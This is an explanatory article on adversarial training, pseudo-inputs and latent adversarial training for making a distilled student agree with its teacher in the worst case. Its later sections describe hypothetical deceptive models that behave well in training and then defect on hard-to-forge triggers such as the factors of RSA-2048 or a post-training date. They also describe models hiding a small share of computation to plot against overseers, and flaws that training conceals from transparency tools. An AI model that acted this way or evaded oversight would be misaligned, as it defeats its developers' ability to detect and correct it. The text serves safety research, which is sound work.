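# Adversarial training and relaxation methods for worst-case agreement between a student and its teacher

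## What worst-case agreement with a teacher means

Engineers often replace a slow or expensive system (the *teacher*) with a fast neural network (the *student*) that learns to imitate it. Ordinary training makes the two agree on average over inputs like those in the training data, but even a student that agrees very closely on average can give a very different answer on an input it wasn't trained on. In adversarial training, a person, a program or another model (the *adversary*) searches for inputs on which the student differs from the teacher, and the student then trains on them. Relaxation methods let the adversary propose things other than concrete inputs, such as descriptions of a whole class of inputs or changes to the student's internal states. Both aim for *worst-case agreement*, which means that the student's output stays within a stated distance of the teacher's on every input in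 a stated set.

### Fast copies of slow systems

Training a student on a teacher's answers is usually called *distillation*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that training can use a huge amount of computation and need not run in real time, whereas a service with many users has to answer quickly and with little computation. Their teacher was either one very large network or an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. The teacher gives a probability for every class, and the student learns to reproduce all of these "soft targets" as well as the right answer. Even the small probabilities carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot.

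To make those small numbers count in training, Hinton and colleagues divided each of the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A higher $\tau$ flattens the distribution. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and runs at $\tau = 1$ afterwards. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets.

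In another trial, they removed every 3 from the examples on which the student learned from the teacher. The student then made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of these errors came from a single badly set number, the student's bias for the class "3", and after the researchers adjusted it, the student misclassified only 14 threes. The student had learned a good deal about a digit it had never seen, but it was still unreliable on the inputs its training left out, and the test revealed this only because it included threes.

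*Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles* (2023) distinguishes response-based, feature-based and relation-based knowledge, all of which a student can learn from a teacher. Worst-case agreement concerns the student's responses (its outputs), regardless of how it computes them.

### A teacher that grows with its student

For Hinton and colleagues, the teacher exists before distillation starts and stays fixed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a scheme in which each round builds a new teacher from the last student, in order to train models on tasks too large for one person to perform or judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert H answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model X. H poses a subquestion, X answers it, H poses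 another, and after a fixed number of these H composes a final answer. This process is called *amplification*, and the combined system, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, is the teacher. In the distillation step, X trains to predict the combined system's answers to questions sampled from some distribution. The improved X then makes the combined system stronger, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for training a model to imitate its own amplified version.

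*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, explains that AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. A slow tree search uses a network to choose moves, and the network then learns to predict the search's results directly. But AlphaGo Zero has an external score, which Christiano's scheme lacks. In his scheme, a good answer is defined only by the human's way of splitting up questions and combining answers.

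Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X learned almost as quickly as a model with access to the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that the cycle can run, but they have little bearing on rare inputs, because X was trained on an average over sampled questions. The researchers also say that the experiments leave open whether people can split up real problems in this way.

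Rare inputs matter more in this scheme than in ordinary distillation. Christiano and colleagues expect the student to discard the decomposition and find shortcuts, so its agreement on sampled questions gives no structural reason to expect agreement elsewhere. The student also becomes part of the next teacher, so a fault that survives one round can enter the answers used to train the next student unless the human notices it. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says the scheme seems to need, among other things, a distillation step that robustly preserves the teacher's alignment with its overseer's values.

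### The average and the maximum

Write $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ for the student's and the teacher's answers to an input $x$, and $d$ for a measure of the distance between two answers. Ordinary distillation makes this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,d(S(x), T(x))\,\big]$$

This is the expected distance when $x$ comes from the training distribution $D$. Worst-case agreement over a set of inputs $X$ (no longer the model of the last few paragraphs) is a different demand:

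$$\max_{x \in X}\, d(S(x), T(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the stated distance, and a *counterexample* is any input in $X$ on which the two answers lie further apart than that.

A student can have a tiny average distance from its teacher and still fail a worst-case requirement. In an invented example, let $d$ run from 0 for identical answers to 1 for opposite ones. Student A gives the teacher's exact answer on every input except those that contain one particular string, where $d = 1$. If that string occurs in one training input in a billion, A's average distance is $10^{-9}$. Student B is off by 0.001 on every input, so its average distance is a million times larger. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, B still meets the worst-case requirement, while A fails it because its largest distance is 1.

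More data of the same kind would hardly help. About nine in ten samples of a hundred million training inputs would not contain the string, and on those samples A's training loss would equal that of a perfect copy. Ten billion user queries would still contain the string about ten times. Anyone who knows the string can also type it, however rare it is in the training data.

Real systems show the same gap between typical and worst behaviour. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes but failed completely on some very simple ones. Random sampling almost never produced these mazes, but a deliberate search did. In their work on testing agents, this kind of search could find in minutes failures that random testing would have taken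 days to find or missed entirely.

Whether worst-case agreement matters depends on the stakes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish settings where a single failure can be catastrophic from those where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is the right aim.

How demanding worst-case agreement is depends largely on the choice of $X$. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues use the same maximum to assess finished models. They measure a model's largest deviation from a trusted reference model over what they call a certification set. This set should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, however improbable, and they give the example of a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. Once an input is in the set, its likelihood does not affect the maximum.

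### Full agreement and two weaker targets

A small network may be unable to agree with its teacher on every input. Hinton and colleagues remark that a small model typically cannot match its teacher's soft targets exactly, and much of the mismatch may be harmless. One weaker requirement is that the student agree with the teacher wherever a departure would be catastrophic. Another drops the teacher's answer and requires only *acceptability*, Christiano's minimal standard, under which behaviour may be mistaken or unhelpful but never catastrophic.

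*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's two conditions for any such standard. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptable behavior should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting are both acceptable.

The three targets give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

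| What the student does on some input | Full agreement | Agreement where a departure would be catastrophic | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessly declines, where the teacher answers | fails | passes | passes |
| Gives the same dangerous answer as the teacher | passes | passes | fails |
| Gives a dangerous answer, where the teacher's is safe | fails | fails | fails |

Both weaker targets require a way to recognise catastrophes. *Learning with catastrophes* assumes that an oracle is available during training to judge whether a record of the agent's observations and actions is catastrophic. Full agreement is more convenient because it requires only the teacher's answers and a measure of distance.

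The drawback of that convenience, shown in the table's middle row, is that a faithful student copies its teacher's faults and is badly wrong wherever the teacher is. If $d$ obeys the triangle inequality and the teacher's answer lies within $\eta$ of the correct one, the student's lies within $\eta + \varepsilon$. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not necessarily a danger, since the newer model may have found a useful pattern that the reference model lacks. The value of worst-case agreement depends on whether the teacher is trustworthy on unusual inputs as well as familiar ones.

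### Search, label, train, repeat

The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Search $X$ for an input on which the student departs from the teacher by more than $\varepsilon$.
2. Take the teacher's answer to that input as the label.
3. Train the student on the input and its label, along with the ordinary data.
4. Search again, against the changed student.

The first two steps overlap, because confirming a counterexample requires running the teacher on it. With a slow teacher, these runs can take more time than anything else.

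In mathematical form the loop is an attempt to solve a min-max problem, where $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in X} \; d(S_\theta(x), T(x))$$

The adversary works on the inner maximum and training works on the outer minimum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a close relative of this formula the standard way to think about image classifiers that tiny changes to a picture can mislead:

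$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the adversary picks from a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ allows each pixel to change by at most a small fixed amount. The pictures these changes can produce form a "ball" around $x$. The formula averages the maximum loss in each ball, so it falls between the two objectives above.

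Their tool for the inner maximum is *projected gradient descent*. The gradient of the loss tells the adversary, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the student's error. The adversary shifts every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. If the result has left the ball, it moves back to the nearest permitted picture, which is the "projection", and then it takes another step from there. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$:

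$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

"Descent" is a slight misnomer because the adversary increases the loss by descending on its negative. The network then trains on the altered picture instead of the original.

The resulting networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest adversaries tested. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that no adversary relying on gradients alone will do much better, but concede that isolated maxima with far higher loss may exist. Student A's fault is such a maximum, since nothing in its behaviour on ordinary inputs has to point towards the string.

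### Near known inputs, or anywhere

Image researchers have a good reason to search only a small ball around each labeled image. A slightly altered picture of a sloth is still a picture of a sloth, so the original label still applies. A teacher removes that reason because it can label any input. The remaining reason to restrict the search is that searching all inputs is difficult. Even with only black and white pixels, there are about $10^{236}$ possible pictures at MNIST's size of 28 by 28. Text poses a further problem for gradient-based search, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can.

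Wei and colleagues suggest using the whole input space as the certification set for simple tabular data, and a union of balls around known examples for richer data. The balls need not be small, and if they are, they can leave out the inputs that matter most. For example, Hinton's student trained without threes would do well if the search stayed close to examples of the other nine digits. According to Kohli and colleagues, most work on adversarial examples up to 2019 dealt with small perturbations, typically of images, so success there is little evidence of meeting the full worst-case requirement.

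### Coverage

The largest distance a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum over $X$, which may be much larger. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak adversaries had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

The *coverage* of a finished search is the set of inputs, or the share of a distribution, about which it supports a claim. A lender's model that takes three yes-or-no answers has eight possible inputs, so running the student and teacher on all eight covers everything. Projected gradient descent strictly covers only the points it evaluated, and any claim about the rest of the ball needs a further argument. Random testing supports a claim about a share of the distribution but doesn't identify the inputs in the remainder. A certificate, which is a checkable proof that a stated set contains no counterexample, would cover that whole set.

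Every method of this kind then raises two questions. The first is which departures from the teacher its searches found and whether training removed them. The second is what we can reasonably believe about the student after a search finds none.

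## Proposals to relax the adversary's task

The loop of search, labelling and training removes only the departures that an adversary finds. Christiano argued in 2018 that some failures will always escape a search for concrete inputs, and he suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn developed parts of his suggestion into more specific schemes in 2019 and 2022. The proposals differ mainly in what the adversary may propose instead of a concrete input, which also determines what we could conclude about the student if the adversary found nothing.

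### Malign and benign failures

Christiano first narrowed the target to *malign* failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. In a *benign* failure, the system performs badly because it has no good way to handle an unfamiliar situation. It may behave erratically or be open to exploitation by an attacker. If a student that imitates a medical adviser gives a muddled answer because a drug name is misspelt, the failure is benign. It would be malign if the student gave skilful, persuasive advice that kept patients dependent on it.

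Christiano thinks eliminating every benign failure is neither necessary nor possible. He is more hopeful about malign failures, which he thinks are less likely to arise and may be avoidable even in the worst case. Avoiding only malign failures is a different goal from full agreement with a teacher, because a muddled answer and a manipulative one can differ equally from the teacher's.

The line between the two is sometimes unclear. Christiano's example is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small mistake in the prediction looks benign, but it leads the system to pursue the wrong goal with full competence. He hoped that training systems to be *corrigible* (roughly, to help people stay in control and correct mistakes) would make the line clearer, but he called this hope highly speculative.

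Christiano also assumes an overseer considerably more capable than the student, which can recognise a malign failure from an input and the student's answer. Amplification would supply this overseer, so in his scheme it is the teacher itself, a human working with copies of the student. He suspects that earlier pessimism about reliability arose partly because researchers imagined a model much smarter than its overseer.

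### Why a search misses some failures

Christiano gives a hypothetical example in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A search with a thousand times more computing power would then find only about ten more failures, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Deployment is in effect also a search, so if a deployed student meets new situations a million times faster than the adversary could invent them, it would run into about twenty failures that the adversary never found.

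Some of Christiano's remedies strengthen the adversary without changing its task. Developers could give it tools for reading the student's internal workings, or amplify it in the same way as the overseer. Other remedies change the task. Developers could put the system's inputs in a simpler form that is easier to fake. They could also count the adversary as successful when the student's internal reasoning looks likely to lead to catastrophe in some other situation, or let the adversary directly control part of the student's internal computation.

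A thought experiment by Christiano shows why a stronger adversary may not be enough. A model behaves badly only on inputs that contain the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody knew those factors when Christiano wrote.

Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding the pair is far harder. It is easy to confirm that 43 times 47 is 2,021, but someone who starts from 2,021 has to try one divisor after another. At 617 digits, every published method for ordinary computers is too slow to be practical. An adversary could therefore read the model's whole program, understand exactly when it misbehaves, and still be unable to write an input that makes it do so. If somebody later publishes the factors, the deployed model may well encounter them.

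This case is harder than a student that fails on one rare string, because an adversary who can read that student's program may be able to copy the string out of it. The RSA-2048 model contains only the test, which doesn't reveal the answer.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's development of Christiano's proposal, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. One plausible condition is the date. If a model's training data include a lot of web text, the date is a good clue to whether training has ended, and the model could behave badly only on inputs from after training. An adversary can write a future date in an input, but it can't include the actual news from that date.

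Some conditions may have no solution. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits. Cryptographers strongly suspect that some text produces 512 zeroes, but nobody has proved it. If a model misbehaves only on such a text, an overseer can't establish that a failing input exists, whereas it knows that RSA-2048 has factors.

Hubinger is worried about *deceptive* models, which behave acceptably during training in order to pursue some other goal later. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a check for the factors of RSA-2048 by accident, but a deceptive model would have a reason to look for signs of deployment that no adversary can forge. People who doubt that training will produce deceptive models can still take the example as a limit on what a search for concrete inputs can guarantee.

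### Pseudo-inputs

In a 2019 follow-up to his original argument, Christiano proposed that the adversary should only have to describe a failing input, and he called such a description a *pseudo-input*. For example, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" takes one line to write and picks out exactly the inputs that matter. The overseer then judges what the student would do on such an input, and training penalises the student if that behaviour is unacceptable.

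Pseudo-inputs make the adversary's task much easier but the overseer's much harder. The overseer can't run the student on an input that nobody can write, so it has to judge the student's behavior from knowledge of how the student works.

Christiano set two requirements for the scheme. It must remain easy enough for a student to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if a student fails on any pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a failure easily. These requirements are in tension, because giving the adversary more freedom makes its search easier but also makes it harder for even a good student to pass.

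For this reason Christiano would restrict which descriptions count as pseudo-inputs. "An input that contains X" is valid, but a description of inputs on which the student would turn murderous is not, because it includes the failure itself. Even a perfectly good student would count as failing on it, so no amount of training could help.

### Sound relaxations

A relaxation is *sound* if every real failure shows up as a relaxed failure. Let $X$ be the set of real inputs and $R$ the set of things the relaxed adversary may propose. Soundness then means:

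$$\exists x \in X:\ \text{student fails on } x \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists r \in R:\ \text{overseer counts a failure on } r$$

So if there are no relaxed failures, there are no real ones either. But a relaxed failure may be a false alarm, meaning that it doesn't correspond to anything that could happen.

Suppose the teacher takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns it unchanged, and the student does the same. A relaxed adversary may give the student one number and the teacher another. This relaxation is sound because the two numbers can be equal, so it includes every real case. But the adversary can also give the student 1 and the teacher 0, and report a distance of 1 between two identical systems. A perfect copy then fails, which violates the requirement that a good student be able to pass. A search restricted to real inputs has the opposite weakness. It is trivially sound and never raises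 a false alarm, but it fails on the RSA-2048 model.

A pseudo-input scheme is only as sound as the overseer's predictions. A complete description of a real input is itself a pseudo-input, so the adversary can propose any input on which the student fails, but the overseer must still recognize the failure. If it wrongly predicts that the student would ignore the factors of RSA-2048, it counts no failure, even though the adversary has named exactly the right class of inputs. Soundness also guarantees only that a relaxed failure exists whenever a real one does. To conclude anything from an unsuccessful search, we need a reason to think that the adversary would have found such a failure, so Christiano also requires that failures be easy to find.

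Christiano arrived at relaxation partly through formal verification, in which researchers try to prove that no bad input exists. The crudest proof lists every input and checks that the system behaves well on each. For a system with 300 yes-or-no inputs, the list would have about $10^{90}$ entries. Shorter proofs are possible but must rule out more than the real inputs. A proof in first-order logic, for example, starts from axioms about the system and its surroundings. An adversary defeats it by finding any mathematical structure that obeys the axioms and contains an attack, even if the structure doesn't match reality. Christiano therefore sees each proof method as permitting a larger set of attacks, chosen to make both the proof and the search for an attack manageable.

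From this he suggests that a slow, reliable model could serve as the specification for verifying a fast one, which would make verification a form of distillation. He also proposes an approach for cases where nobody can write an exact specification. Developers would extend a judge of real catastrophes to cover relaxed attacks as well, then train an adversary against the extended judge. The result would have what he calls a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a certificate in the usual sense. However, nothing guarantees that a judge who is reliable about real events will also be reliable about partly described ones.

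### Weighting pseudo-inputs by probability

A rule that simply permits some pseudo-inputs and forbids others seemed unnatural to Hubinger, because some situations are far more likely to come up in deployment than others. He treats a pseudo-input as a condition $\alpha$ that is either true or false of any given input. Let $F$ be the event that the student behaves unacceptably on an input drawn from deployment. His approximation is:

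$$P(F) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, P(F \mid \alpha)$$

$P(\alpha)$ is the probability that the condition $\alpha$ holds in deployment, and $P(F \mid \alpha)$ is the probability of a failure when it does. Multiplying the two removes the need to forbid the pseudo-inputs that Christiano had to rule out. For example, "an input that makes the student want to kill everyone" gives $P(F \mid \alpha) = 1$ for any student, but for a good student both $P(\alpha)$ and the product are practically zero.

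The product $P(\alpha)\,P(F \mid \alpha)$ equals $P(F \text{ and } \alpha)$, the probability that the condition holds and the student fails. This can't exceed $P(F)$, so the maximum over $\alpha$ is a lower bound on the probability of failure. The two are equal only when a single $\alpha$ holds for all the failures, except for a set of failures with probability zero.

Suppose a student's failures fall into ten separate families that never overlap, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The true probability of failure is then 1 in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$. Different pseudo-inputs give different answers:

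| Pseudo-input | $P(\alpha)$ | $P(F \mid \alpha)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact description of one family | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Loose description that takes in one family and many harmless inputs | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Two families joined by "or" | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| All ten families joined by "or" | $10^{-4}$ | 1 | $10^{-4}$ |
| Any input at all | 1 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |

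If the adversary can describe only one family at a time, the maximum is a tenth of the real failure rate. Developers who accept any student that scores below $2 \times 10^{-5}$ would accept this one, although its real failure rate is five times their limit. The maximum is also a poor measure of progress. Training could remove nine of the ten families and cut the real failure rate by 90%, and the maximum would still be $10^{-5}$. To correct for this, developers would have to know how many families there are, which is part of what the search was meant to establish.

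Letting the adversary join families with "or" solves the arithmetic problem, but the adversary then has to know about all ten. The pseudo-input "any input at all" also gives the exact answer and needs no adversary, but it leaves the original question to whoever estimates the probabilities. Hubinger accepts this. He even allows the pseudo-input "an input on which the student behaves unacceptably", and notes that all the difficulty then lies in estimating its probability.

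In Hubinger's scheme, the amplified system proposes a pseudo-input and also estimates both probabilities, and the student's penalty depends on their product. Some of these probabilities are odd, because a fixed program's behavior on a described input may be a mathematical fact, with no chance involved. Hubinger therefore suggests asking the overseer what it would pay for a contract that returns \$1 if the student fails and the condition holds, and refunds the purchase price if the condition is false.

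Hubinger gives two reasons to use an adversary when one could ask the overseer for $P(F)$ directly. First, the set of permitted pseudo-inputs gives the overseer a way to break the question up, and can force the adversary to present its case in a form that is easy to check. Second, the adversary gets its own training signal, because it can learn to find pseudo-inputs with a high product.

The deployment distribution depends on the student, because how people use and attack a finished system depends on what it does, and training keeps changing that. The overseer's estimates of $P(\alpha)$ therefore help shape the deployment distribution, but the formula treats that distribution as fixed.

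### What the overseer would have to know

In this scheme the overseer is built from the student, which creates two difficulties that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls the recursion problem and the oversight problem. The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer acceptable if the student inside it isn't. The oversight problem is how an acceptable overseer could make an unacceptable student acceptable.

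Hubinger's first answer to recursion is to keep humans in the loop, at least early on. He adds that the guarantee has to hold only for students that actually arise during training, so it doesn't matter if the method would fail on a thoroughly deceptive student, as long as none ever appears. One way to prevent such a student from appearing is to build the overseer from an older version of the student that developers already trust. Suppose a student would need at least 1,000 training steps (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one) before it could fool an overseer built from its earlier self. That overseer could then run a binary search over the versions saved since. About ten inspections would find the step at which bad behaviour entered, provided that it persisted from then on, and training could restart from just before that step. This safeguard would fail if the ability to deceive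 appeared suddenly.

For oversight he sets four conditions, where $p$ is the highest acceptable probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment:

1. If the overseer thinks the student's probability is below $p$, it really is below $p$.
2. If the student's real probability is above $p$, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of this.
3. Finding that pseudo-input is not too hard for the adversary.
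4. Some student exists that is not too hard to find and that the overseer can confidently place below $p$.

To meet the first condition, the overseer needs good estimates of both factors in the formula. Estimating $P(\alpha)$ requires knowing a good deal about deployment, though rough estimates are enough for most conditions as long as the product is still low. Estimating $P(F \mid \alpha)$ is harder because the overseer can't test the student on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger argues that a condition the student can't detect shouldn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer can ignore it. The overseer contains the student, so it should also know about any condition the student can detect.

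That last step is doubtful, because a network can respond to a feature of its input without being able to name the feature when a human asks, and a deceptive network might not name it even if it could. Including copies of the student in the overseer doesn't by itself reveal such features.

The second and third conditions become much easier to meet if the overseer is sceptical. Hubinger has it start out highly uncertain and stay that way about anything it can't see into. The adversary then only has to point to some part of the student that nobody understands and name a plausible failure that might be there, rather than prove that the failure exists. Scepticism in effect makes the relaxation sound, because real failures in unreadable parts of the network will count as relaxed failures. However, harmless unreadable parts will count as failures too.

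He therefore considers the fourth condition the most critical. A good student must be verifiably good, with high certainty, and scepticism now works against it. It must also perform about as well as students that nobody can interpret, or developers will prefer those.

Several of Hubinger's hard cases expand the overseer's job further. A student may behave well only because it hasn't had the time or information to work out that deception would benefit it. The overseer then has to judge what the student would become in every situation it might meet in deployment. A student with an acceptable goal might also run its own learning process, which could produce something unacceptable. Another student might contain a model of what the overseer finds unacceptable, and could use it either to behave well or to pick out moments when the overseer wouldn't notice anything wrong. He suggests that the student's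 training history could help the overseer tell the difference.

He concludes that the scheme depends almost entirely on *transparency*, meaning how far the overseer can see into the student. It should mostly work if a student can be made transparent enough for the overseer to verify it without losing much performance, and he gives it little chance otherwise. He expects developers to need some combination of inspecting a student after training, rewarding it during training for being readable, and choosing a design that is easier to read from the start. The overseer would have to find out what the student knows about the world, what its goals are, which conditions its good behaviour depends on, and what it would do in situations that nobody can construct.

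Hubinger sketches two designs. One keeps the student's picture of the world, its search procedure and its objective in separate parts. The overseer would check the objective in detail but only confirm that the other parts favour no particular values. The other design trains a pure predictor with no objective, and a human reads its picture of the world and makes the decisions. He doubts that a human working this way could keep up with more autonomous systems. Both designs depend on transparency tools that didn't exist when he wrote in 2019. He explains what those tools would have to achieve but doesn't show that anyone can build them.

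### Do malign failures leave traces in training?

The overseer's task would be much smaller if it only had to study the student on ordinary training inputs. Christiano argues that this might be enough to detect malign failures. He imagines aliens who simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. They take some humans out of the simulation and give them problems, and the humans solve every one. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always solve the problems they are given. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a way to escape. The motive that would cause the later failure is already present while the humans solve ordinary problems.

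The argument has four steps:

1. A malign failure takes competence, because the student has to act skilfully towards a wrong goal.
2. Gradient descent makes a network competent only through the parts that do something on training inputs.
3. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that already runs during training.
4. An overseer who understands what that machinery does on training inputs could see the failure coming.

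The first step is true by definition, but the definition leaves out catastrophes that take no skill. A student that controls a valve in a chemical plant could cause a disaster without planning, by opening the valve whenever one rare string appears. The argument doesn't apply to such a student, though the student would still fail any test of acceptability.

The second step is justified in simple cases. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their combined input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero on every training input, the gradient for its weights is also zero, so training on those inputs can't make it useful. But this requires the unit to output zero throughout the network's training. A unit may learn something during early training on a broad range of text, then output zero on every input used in later distillation, and it may keep what it learned. The step also doesn't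 apply to weights set by hand.

Christiano claims only that the intelligent parts of a network must do something on the training inputs, because performing well there is the only thing that made them intelligent. One could object that this assumes networks can't behave intelligently on unfamiliar inputs, which would be risky to assume about very capable systems. Christiano replied that he doesn't assume this, and that the intelligent parts might work just as well on those inputs.

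If the first two steps hold, the third follows, but it explains little about what turns the machinery towards a bad goal. In the RSA-2048 model, the skilled parts run all the time, and they are redirected by a small test that comes out negative on every training input. Christiano also claims that a model which would fail malignly under some condition must in some sense be testing for that condition during training. This is true of the RSA-2048 model but less clearly true of the mathematicians in his example, who needn't be checking for any particular way out. They only need a general ability to recognise an opportunity, which a perfectly loyal mathematician also has.

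The fourth step is the weakest. The overseer would see a planning ability that serves good ends on every training input, and would have to work out from its structure that it would serve bad ends on other inputs. A student might also use 99% of its computation to act just as a well-behaved one would, and 1% to work out whether and how to turn against its overseers. It could hide the 1% in so many ways that finding it could require a nearly complete understanding of the network. Christiano warns that the whole discussion is extremely subtle and that an imprecise version could easily go wrong. The argument is a good reason to look for dangerous skills in a student's ordinary activity, but a much weaker reason to expect that activity to reveal when the student would misuse them.

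### Training against the overseer's warnings

If the overseer foresees a failure, the natural next step is to create suitable training data and train the failure away. Christiano warns that after many rounds, this training may have removed exactly the failures that the overseer can understand and left the ones it can't.

For example, suppose developers train 1,000 students, 100 of which have a malign flaw, and a transparency tool flags 90 of the flawed students and none of the good ones. If the developers discard every flagged student, 10 of the remaining 910 are flawed, or about 1.1%. Suppose they instead train each flagged student until the flag disappears, and in half of these cases the training hides the flaw without removing it. All 1,000 students then pass, and 55 of them (5.5%) are flawed. That is fewer than the original 100, but it is five times the share that remains after discarding,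 and the tool can no longer detect any of them.

Christiano would train against a transparency signal only if he had a lot of faith in the transparency tools. Otherwise, he says, developers who see one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a more general version of this point about "helper" systems, which assist in training or overseeing a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly provides its training signal. The risk is lower when the main system is trained toward a goal largely independent of the helper's output, for example when the helper is an interpretability tool that only checks whether the system has developed an internal search for goals of its own. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computation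 it has to develop an exploit.

This suggests keeping at least one tool out of training and using it only for audits. In the invented example, an independent tool that caught nine in ten of the 55 hidden flaws would miss only five or six. But if the two tools share blind spots, whatever hides a flaw from one would probably hide it from the other.

A sceptical overseer could instead fail the student by default whenever it can't read the student, so that making a flaw unreadable gains nothing. This works against a student that becomes opaque, but is less effective against one whose internals look readable but give a false picture.

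Overseers could also watch the student throughout training to see a flaw as it forms. A later research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, aims to describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains, flag deceptive alignment and *reward hacking* (earning a high score in ways that nobody intended), and train against those flags. An optional part would check whether an output looks good "for the right reasons", which bears directly on the worry about hidden flaws. ARC says this would be possible in principle if all the ingredients work as hoped. None of these replies removes Christiano's worry, and the case for discarding flagged students is stronger when developers trust their tools less.

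### Altering internal states directly

With pseudo-inputs, the overseer has to predict what the student would do on an input that nobody can write. Jermyn's 2022 proposal, *latent adversarial training* (LAT), avoids some of this guesswork by letting the adversary change the student's *activations*, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next, while the student processes an ordinary input. Jermyn calls the adversary the Surgeon and the student the Agent. The Surgeon might, for example, induce thoughts of hurting people when the input is harmless. Training then gives the Agent safeguards against acting on such thoughts.

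In the simplest version of the RSA-2048 model, one activation records whether the factors have appeared. The Surgeon can set that activation to "yes" without factoring anything. The model then misbehaves on an ordinary input, and the overseer has a real output to judge.

Jermyn's first concern about LAT is that an unrestricted Surgeon can make any model fail. If the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", the Surgeon can always push the final layer's activations towards that word. Even a safe model would fail this attack, so failing it is no evidence that a model is unsafe. Jermyn would probably forbid the Surgeon from changing activations in the last few layers. Christiano had seen the same problem in 2018, when he listed giving the adversary control over internal computation among his remedies. He wanted the adversary to be able to produce any failure that could arise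 naturally, but not to be able to cause a catastrophe in every model.

Soundness depends on how large a change the Surgeon can make. Suppose the activation in the RSA-2048 model is normally 0, rises to 10 when the factors appear, and triggers bad behaviour above 5. If the Surgeon can change the activation by at most 3, the Surgeon can never trigger the behaviour. The relaxation is then unsound, because a real failure exists and no permitted change reveals it. With a limit of 6, the Surgeon finds the failure. Training might then remove the bad behaviour, or it might only raise the threshold from 5 to 8. With the higher threshold, the model would pass every permitted attack and still misbehave when the factors appeared.

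A limit of 10 would solve the problem in this toy model, but in a real network nobody knows which activations matter or how far they would have to move. The test for the factors could be spread across thousands of activations in a deliberately confusing way, and the change needed to switch it on might then be almost any size.

Larger limits also cause more false alarms. A student that helps with negotiations may need machinery for predicting a hostile opponent's actions. A strong enough Surgeon could connect that machinery to the student's own output, causing a harmless student to fail. LAT is useful only if dangerous students are easier to push into bad behaviour than safe ones. This is plausible for a deceptive student, which already has the bad behaviour and needs only a trigger, but it depends on how training structures real networks. Researchers have since begun to test LAT on models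 with planted failures.

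## Experiments that train a student on its disagreements with a teacher

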